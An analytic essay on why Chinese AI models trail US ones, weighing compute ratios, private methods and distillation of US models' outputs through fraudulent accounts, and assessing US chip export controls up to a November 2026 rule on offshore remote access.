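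Companies that have plenty of chips but still trail are stronger evidence that the lead comes from secrets. Amazon is among the world's largest buyers of AI hardware, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's count, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than seven times the estimate for GPT-5, yet it scored lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later. A large stock of chips is therefore not enough to match Anthropic and OpenAI. Some Chinese laboratories seem to have more of whatever else is needed than Amazon does, though Amazon may have used little of its compute on Ergo.

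If leads come from secrets, followers' capabilities should also jump suddenly, because a follower that learns a method gains its full benefit at once. R1 fits this pattern well, scoring six points more on the ECI than DeepSeek-V3 with about 20% more training compute. If reasoning training was OpenAI's secret in September 2024, the secret lasted about four months. A company that keeps finding new methods, each of which rivals work out after four to eight months, would hold a steady lead of four to eight months. A constant compute ratio would also produce a steady lead, so the stable gap since 2025 is consistent with either explanation.

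Chinese developers also develop their own methods. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a change to the connections between a network's layers that, in Moonshot's experiments, matched the usual design with 20% less training compute. Moonshot published the method, so it counts as shared progress and closes the gap only if the leading developers don't adopt it.

### What copying would predict

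A model trained on a leader's outputs, a method called distillation, should stay close behind the leader without overtaking it, and should do best on the kinds of task whose answers it has seen. It should also fall further behind when the leader restricts access. Chinese models fit the first two predictions, but so would models trained with limited compute and tuned to public benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results, an explanation that is plausible but hard to check from test scores.

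Events in 2026 roughly tested the third prediction. US companies tightened their defences against distillation, and from late July Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper models for about three months. Many observers took the lull as proof that Chinese companies depended on distilling US models. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese opinion column, calls it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index.

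K3.1 Pro refutes the strongest version of the claim, that progress would stop once access ended, but not the weaker versions. The model builds on K3, Moonshot could have gathered any training data from US models before the defences were in place, and three months is a normal gap between flagship models. A new Chinese base model, trained entirely after the restrictions, would be a better test.

### What the compute ratio predicts

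A more direct check is to put a compute ratio into the lead formula, assume that neither side has better private methods, and compare the result with the measured gap. Outsiders don't know the true ratio, but they can use several estimates instead.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November, Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest, so Colossus 2 is about 14 times as large. Based on Epoch AI's list of record holders, Horinger is now about as large as the world's largest site was in August 2024, about 27 months ago. The formula gives a shorter lag because methods improve as well as hardware.

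*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. For single models, Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 give a ratio of 11 to 1. The ratio is largest for chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its chip output provides about 200 times as much computing power.

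The table gives the predicted gap for three values of g, the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. The values 12 and 50 come from the earlier examples. The third, 30, is the product of fivefold growth in training compute and the sixfold growth in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated.

| Compute ratio | g = 12 | g = 30 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese supercomputers, 5 to 1 | 7.8 months | 5.7 | 4.9 |
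| GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, 11 to 1 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, 14 to 1 | 12.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 200 to 1 | 25.6 | 18.7 | 16.3 |

The last row is far above every recent measurement, so Chinese developers can't be relying on Huawei's current output alone. The national ratio, by contrast, predicts almost exactly the gap that Epoch AI and CAISI find. By that estimate, compute could explain the entire lead without secrets. But the estimate dates from 2025 and relies on public data, which may miss many Chinese machines. A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much its best laboratory has.

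At g = 12, the Horinger ratio predicts a gap of 12.8 months, longer than the measured seven. To account for the difference, Chinese developers would have to get 3.3 times as much from each unit of compute as their US rivals. At g = 30, they would have to get about twice as much. At g = 50, the prediction agrees with CAISI's eight months, so there is no discrepancy to explain unless one prefers the shorter measurements.

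Chinese laboratories are unlikely to be three times as efficient, and there are simpler explanations. One is that a smaller site can complete the same training run by taking longer. At 30% of peak speed, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than that, and Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 did too. Huawei's chips would probably do worse than 30%, but even at half that speed the run would take little more than three months. Colossus 2 could finish it in just over three days, but that advantage matters more for how many experiments a company can run than for whether it can train a frontier model.

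Chinese companies also don't have to train on Huawei's hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep choosing Western chips where they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. A comparison of two sites leaves out the compute these companies get from chips bought legally, rented abroad or smuggled.

The remaining explanations concern methods. The formula assumes that both sides use shared methods equally well, but a company short of chips has more reason to adopt every published efficiency improvement. Distillation and skipping experiments that the leaders have already run would also make Chinese developers appear to get more from each unit of compute. Each of these would make the measured gap shorter than expected from the hardware, even if Chinese researchers had no better secrets than American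 ones.

The next year or so should help distinguish these explanations. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, while the record for a single site has been doubling every seven months. If both continue, Horinger will fall from 7% of the largest site to under 3%, and the predicted gap will lengthen by three to five months. If the measured gap stays the same, that would mean Chinese developers get their compute elsewhere or make up for the lack of it through methods and copying. If it widens as predicted, that would be the best evidence so far that chips determine the size of the gap.

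## Can rivals copy a lead by training on a model's outputs?

US officials and companies often blame copying for how narrow the gap is. The main form of copying is distillation, in which a student model is trained on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. If a company sells access to its model, a rival can buy the outputs and train on them without having the teacher's weights, chips or training notes.

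### What a student can learn

When Google researchers developed distillation in 2015, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Commercial services don't provide all of those probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI describes today's version as a kind of synthetic data. The developer collects the teacher's text and trains the student to predict it, much as it would train on web pages.

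How much a student model learns from another model's outputs depends on what they contain. An answer alone gives only the result, while reasoning text adds the steps. An agent transcript, the record of a model carrying out a task with tools, also shows which actions the model took and what it did when one failed. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured part of this difference by training a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, on outputs from three commercial models. On school-level word problems, training on questions and answers alone raised the student's accuracy from 0.8% to 3.4%, while including the commercial models' reasoning raised it to 52–55%. On harder competition problems, the reasoning helped much less, with accuracy of 12–16% compared with 11% for answers alone. Perhaps the student mainly learned to write out steps it could already do.

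CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a teacher model can also clean training data and grade a student model's work. Grading is valuable because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another language takes a very capable model.

Training on a teacher's outputs saves compute because the teacher's developer has already spent compute on the failed attempts. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 tries. Reinforcement learning then needs about 100 attempts to produce one success to learn from, while a good teacher may supply a correct solution on the first request. After training on a few thousand such solutions, the student succeeds more often, so its own reinforcement learning needs less compute. The teacher also runs on its owner's chips, so a company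 that can't buy enough hardware can in effect use the owner's by paying for answers.

### What a student can't learn this way

A model's outputs show what it can do, but very little about how its developer built it. A student model may learn to write good proofs from a teacher model's proofs, but its developer won't find out which data, training schedule or failed experiments made the teacher good at them. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of training but can't be used to steal a model wholesale.

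The student's developer also needs its own training system. Reinforcement learning requires the student's own attempts rather than another model's, and according to Lambert, generating them takes most of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a teacher's data gives reasoning training an excellent start, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress.

The ability to do long tasks is especially hard to copy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitating a trained model's behaviour works badly over many steps. A small mistake can put the student in a situation the teacher's transcripts never covered, where it is more likely to make another. If a student has a 1% chance at each step of making an error it can't recover from, it finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 200-step task only 13% of the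 time. Practising on its own mistakes would help, but that again takes chips.

Benchmark scores can hide these weaknesses. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that two models with the same score may differ in which inputs they fail on, how they use tools or how they handle uncertainty.

### Can a student overtake its teacher?

Epoch AI argues that a company short of compute can only overtake the leaders by finding better methods faster than they do. Copying their methods or outputs mainly helps it catch up. The White House similarly stated in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original.

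As a general rule this is too strict, because a distilled model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus. Lebovic (2026) disputes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity performance of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. A student model can also combine the strengths of several teachers, or use a teacher to grade solutions that the teacher couldn't have written.

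When a student model passes its teacher at some skill, the extra ability has to come from somewhere else, such as its own reinforcement learning or another teacher. Once it is ahead of every available model at that skill, it has no better model to imitate. Distillation is therefore much better at keeping a follower close than at putting it ahead, although a close follower needs a smaller breakthrough of its own to take the lead.

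### How much it adds

Nobody outside the companies has measured how much distillation adds to a leading Chinese model. CNAS points out that a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which requires private data and training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The public evidence comes from smaller or easier cases. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest, while the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by several times for harder science questions, and by a hundred times or more for one mathematics benchmark. Because these reductions vary so much between tests, they are a poor guide to general ability. Looking across a range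 of benchmarks, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a developer several times more efficient but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

The lead formula converts that guess into months. If distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by three, it shortens the gap by 5.3 months when g is 12 and 3.4 months when g is 50. A factor of five shortens it by 7.8 and 4.9 months, respectively. Since the measured gap on unfamiliar tasks is four to eight months, Chinese models without distillation might be 1.5 times or twice as far behind. By these rough estimates, distillation is too important to ignore, but Chinese developers' own work still accounts for much of their progress. A factor of three would also account for nearly all of the 3.3-fold efficiency advantage that the comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 seemed to require at the lowest growth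 rate.

Like stolen weights, distilled skills lose their value as the leaders train better models, so the follower has to keep renewing them.

### What US companies and agencies allege

Accusations go back at least to 2024. Just Security recounts that Microsoft's security researchers that year saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In early 2026 the three leading US developers all published findings. OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China and described a "maturing ecosystem" behind the activity. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model's reasoning.

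Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detail. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token counts in the table are based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens | What Anthropic thinks it wanted |
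|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding agents and tool use |

Lambert compares the total with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Olmo 3, his institute's open model, and thinks that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but it may not be, since Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. The quality of the prompts and answers probably matters more than their number, and researchers have often found that training on a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse.

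On 8 September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six companies of distilling US models, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had accused. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies allege that DeepSeek drew on 12 US models and Moonshot on 18. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out what it spent on distilled data. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they don't accuse it of directing them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

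The evidence that these companies collected outputs on a large scale is fairly strong. Anthropic matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it watched MiniMax's campaign while it was running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But the accusers are competitors and their government, outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence, and heavy use doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. CNAS argues that such capable companies would be making a remarkable mistake if they invested in distillation and it wasn't worthwhile. I expect it is worthwhile, because answers are cheap compared with chips, but it could be so without being the main source of these companies' progress.

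Officials and developers disagree about how much training on US models' outputs has helped Chinese developers catch up. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents. In one project, university researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public measurements fit the second view better. A gain of several times is large, but Chinese developers still had to build models and training systems that could benefit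 from it.

### The Chinese reply and the law

US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

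Distillation is indeed standard. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. But the reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which matter most legally.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the possible legal claims against distillation under US law. Copyright doesn't fit, because a model's outputs generally have no human author. Distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method either. A trade-secret claim would have to treat answers that any customer can buy as secret. Using the outputs to build a competitor often breaks the provider's terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking such terms alone generally doesn't violate the federal computer-fraud law, but using false identities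 to get around a block may. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials could also be wire fraud.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) asked Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests the company doesn't think current law is clear enough. Export law has a similar gap, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat a model's answers as a controlled item. Putting a foreign company on the department's trade blacklist therefore may not stop US providers from serving it.

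### What the defences can do

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but resellers do. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replace those that Anthropic bans. Stricter identity checks make this trade harder, but they also deter ordinary customers.

Developers detect distillation by looking for large numbers of similar requests that target one narrow skill. This works better when they share what they find, because a distiller can spread its requests over several providers. Cloud companies also sell access to the same models and promise their customers privacy, so the developer may never see that traffic. CNAS wants the government to confirm that sharing warning signs doesn't break antitrust or privacy law.

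Hiding a model's reasoning deprives rivals of some of the most useful training material. But *The Distillation Game* found that a student model still learned a fair amount from summaries of the reasoning. An agent's actions are even harder to hide, because customers pay for them and can see the files the agent changes.

The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which could spoil their training data without alerting them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This risk makes it hard to use the method aggressively.

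Withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, is the most reliable defence. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling general access to its models, which is a basic part of the business. A partial restriction also has to hold against every Chinese developer, because once one of them distils a model and publishes the weights of its copy, the others can learn from that copy.

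### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly imposed a much stricter limit, ordering Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A Lawfare analysis from October dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

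Woodward and Rogoyski say the order was "ostensibly" a response to the cybersecurity risk of making such models generally available. They link it to reports that an Anthropic model could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. They don't list distillation among the government's reasons, so the order is not evidence that Washington was trying to stop distillation.

The order did interrupt access, though, which limited the time Moonshot had to use Claude Fable 5. US officials allege that Moonshot distilled the model for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, three days before the order, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Excluding the interruption, Moonshot had about 18 days to use Fable 5 before the announcement, and another 11 before the planned release of the weights. Outputs from Fable 5 could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but they can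 hardly explain its base model.

### Why neither chips nor secrecy closes the channel

In the lead formula, distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute whether the leader is ahead because of chips or because of private methods. A laboratory can keep a data recipe secret and still sell its results with every answer. Chip controls don't stop followers from buying those answers, but they do limit what followers can make of them, since training the student model and running its reinforcement learning both require chips. Anthropic therefore treats distillation as a reason for tighter chip controls, and this reasoning is sound but incomplete.

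Anthropic estimates that cutting off illicit access to both chips and models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study in which tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. If both sides had equally good methods, the formula gives a lead of 7 to 12 months for that ratio, depending on the growth rate g. A 24-month lead would require a compute ratio of 144 to 1 even at the lowest growth rate, or a large advantage in private methods that followers could neither rediscover nor learn from the models' outputs.

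## If leads rest on compute, what can chip export controls achieve?

Chip export controls change one term in the lead formula, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. Halving the follower's compute lengthens the lead by about 3.3 months if g, the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute, is 12, and by 2.1 months if g is 50. To add a year, controls would have to cut the follower's compute to a twelfth of what it would otherwise be if g is 12, or a fiftieth if g is 50. A few thousand smuggled chips therefore hardly matter, but a leak of chips large enough to double the follower's compute would shorten the lead by two or three months.

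### Why governments can control chips

Advanced chips are easier to control than algorithms, which employees can carry out of a company in their heads, because chips are physical goods that very few firms can make. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers want, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) ranks compute among Washington's best policy tools for these reasons. The foreign direct product rule also lets Washington require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

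A licence requirement slows a rival's model development only indirectly, by limiting its chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, RAND researcher Lennart Heim explains that a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer improvements. It can also serve fewer people, perhaps 1 million instead of 10 million, which leaves it with less user data and less revenue to spend on chips for the next model. Heim adds that AI models increasingly help with research, so a company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many of them.

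These effects take years to build up, and stockpiles delay them further. Heim mentions reports that DeepSeek acquired 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls tightened. The argument also holds only if a shortage of chips is what limits the rival. In the same late-2024 interview, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said that renting chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, and that most big Chinese technology companies hadn't steadily raised their spending on AI infrastructure. Weak demand or caution may have held them back as much as the controls did.

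### Chips, tools and rented computing

Controls on finished chips take effect soonest, but they encourage smuggling and substitution. Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly, by limiting what a country can make for itself. A factory without ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, may be stuck making an older generation of chips. Heim estimates the resulting difference in performance at four to six times. The United States has also restricted chip-design software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Heim thinks that limiting this memory hinders running models more than training them.

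For years, neither kind of control covered rented computing. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could use one over the internet, because no hardware crossed the border. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau concluded that its rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed that position in 2014. Until November 2026, a foreign data centre full of Nvidia chips could generally serve Chinese customers.

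### Rules and reversals since 2022

The current policy began in October 2022. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) lists new licence requirements for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer products bound for China, and limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories. Nvidia slightly modified its products to fit the rules and sold them as the A800 and H800, which Heim considers just as effective as the banned versions. The government extended the rules to cover these chips in October 2023, but Nvidia could still sell the slower H20, which was better suited to running models than to training them.

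In December 2024 the government added more tools and high-bandwidth memory to the list. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), industry had leaked the plan in July, and Chinese firms used the time to stockpile enough memory for several years. The Biden administration followed in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

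The new administration then changed course several times. It banned sales of the H20, but in August 2025 it lifted the ban in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that such controls "should not be up for negotiation." Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) recounts that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the US government. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* puts the H200's performance at roughly six times that of the H20. From 15 January 2026, officials reviewed applications for chips of this class one by one, when previously they would almost certainly have refused them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced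 AI Chips* (2026).

These gaps were large. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. Of these, 2.7 million would be A800s, H800s, H20s and similar Nvidia products that the rules had allowed. The other 1.9 million would be Huawei's, many of them probably containing dies (the cut pieces of silicon inside a chip) made in foreign factories. RAND reports that a Chinese proxy company obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC for Huawei, with total computing power equal to about 1 million Nvidia H100s. China never faced tight controls in this period, so its progress up to 2025 is poor evidence of what such controls would do.

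### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule targeting offshore rental. The rule took effect on 19 November without the usual prior comment period, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

| Part of the rule | What now needs a licence | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres anywhere outside the United States | Chips for a centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of shops and social media |
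| Five countries with a high risk of diversion | Any advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files reports |
| Services that began before the rule | Continuing to supply significant computing power to the same customers after 17 February 2027 | Commercial recommender systems |

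The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres and chip sellers to check who owns their customers. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips. Officials will review applications for the data-centre licences case by case. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to use advanced foreign factories, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removes the export classification for model weights, so the rule ends a control on finished models while tightening control over compute.

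"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers a single data centre or several that are linked to work as one. An H100 rates about 15,800 TPP, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, those chips would take about 14 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but under two months for one of 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for a good deal of research. A Chinese company could rent below the limit at many unlinked sites, but it would have to link them to combine them into one large run, and the limit would then cover them together.

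Two larger gaps remain. The exemption for recommender systems depends on how a customer uses the chips, and the same chips can train a language model. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual arrangement. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this showed the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, which quotes McGuire, calls Megaspeed the leading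 example of the trade. The company used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

China's commerce ministry objected at once and promised countermeasures if Washington persists (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Singapore's government replied that it doesn't condone companies using their links to the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and Mustaffa, in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), thinks projects that rely on Chinese demand are at risk. Malaysia's trade minister nevertheless told operators to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres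 must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks froze loans, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If those reports are right, the rule cut supply before officials had ruled on many licence applications.

### How many restricted chips reach China

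SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them. That is about 13 times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger data centre, and as much as Huawei gained from the TSMC dies. These chips would help explain why Chinese models trail by less than one would expect from comparing Horinger with the largest US site.

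The estimate comes from comparing the number of chips that leave the factories with the number that data centres outside China seem to hold. Most of that evidence is private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues offer trade statistics as public support. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that difference arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures, and that trade is legal if it is an ordinary server.

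Prices are better evidence. The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average jumped in 2026. Some expensive servers might contain licensed H200s, but those have to pass through the United States for testing, so they shouldn't be arriving from Malaysia.

The public figures still account for only a fifth to a third of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, enough to buy about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server holds eight chips, together they need roughly 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on private data and on other routes, including re-exports from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source. Customs records also can't identify the chips or show who uses them, and they don't cover rented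 chips. The records make large-scale smuggling very likely, but they don't establish that it amounts to 1.5 gigawatts.

In May 2025, RAND noted that the highest estimates of chip smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands. Even the smaller figure, from trade statistics alone, now implies that over 200,000 chips were smuggled in one year.

### One leading laboratory or a whole industry

RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many products, sell them widely or spread its fixed costs. Similarly, China can find enough chips for a competitive model, even though RAND estimates that it has only 12% of total compute, compared with 77% for the United States. Having less compute limits how many Chinese companies can work at the frontier, how many approaches they can try and how many customers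 they can serve. RAND expected Chinese models to match US ones during 2025, which didn't happen, but its argument doesn't depend on that forecast.

CSIS draws a less reassuring conclusion from similar facts. It argues that national chip totals matter little, because China only needs to concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match the leaders. It judged that China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, then the scale of the largest US training runs, and might keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expects this strategy to fail in the long run, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

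RAND and CSIS disagree mainly about what controls are for. One well-supplied company is enough to defeat controls meant to stop any Chinese laboratory from reaching today's frontier, but it changes much less if the aim is to keep a large advantage in research and everyday use. Public evidence of the concentration that CSIS expects is limited so far. Horinger still has the computing power of only 81,000 H100s, almost a year after the date of the CSIS projections. But CSIS also warns that China might hide large clusters at industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, and outsiders might learn of a breakthrough only a year or two later.

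Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train considerably weakens the case for export controls. Horinger alone could finish a run of that size in about three months, even at a low speed, and it holds only a small part of the chips China has bought, made or smuggled. The disclosure also weakens the long-run half of the CSIS argument, because if frontier runs stay small, it will take longer before one model needs millions of chips.

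Counting the compute used for research partly restores the case for export controls. OpenAI put 9.6% of its research and development compute into final training runs in 2024. A laboratory with the same share and one 10^26 FLOP run a year would need about 110,000 H100s running all year, more than Horinger has. With MiniMax's share of 22.6%, it would need only about 47,000. A follower that can copy what works therefore needs much less compute for research, so controls most constrain a rival that tries to take the lead.

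Serving customers can take even more chips. Running a model requires about two operations per active weight for each token. Suppose 100 million people each send ten requests a day to a model with 100 billion active weights, and each reply takes 1,000 tokens. If chips run at 10% of their peak speed, the service needs about 23,000 H100s. If reasoning brings the total to 10,000 tokens per reply, it needs about 230,000, nearly three times what Horinger has. Heim argues more generally that reasoning models increase demand for chips and so strengthen the case for controls.

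Chinese developers that publish their weights need fewer chips to serve customers abroad, because those customers can run the models on their own chips. But the customers' money then goes to whoever runs the model, which leaves the developer with less to invest. Controls are thus a weak way to keep a rival from training one good model, but they are much better at limiting how many developers can afford to keep trying new methods.

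### Can any single chokepoint hold?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that any single point of control will eventually fail, because smugglers profit from rising demand, developers get more from each chip, and countries gain from using models as well as from building the best one. It proposes adding compute thresholds, limits on who may query powerful models, and identity checks on cloud customers, so that a rival would have to get around all of these at once.

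The evidence on smuggling supports the first of these points, and the measured gap shows that Chinese developers adapt. The point about efficiency is weaker. CNAS accepts that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, but argues that advancing the frontier still takes more compute. Shared efficiency gains also cancel out in the lead formula, so only methods the leader lacks would offset a follower's shortage of chips.

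Export controls can also be worth having even if some chips are smuggled past them. Smuggled chips cost more, come without the maker's support and are hard to gather in one place. The proposed layers would still depend on hardware, because compute thresholds and checks on cloud customers both require knowing who uses large numbers of chips. The November rule, which came seven months after the Chatham House article, includes a version of the cloud checks.

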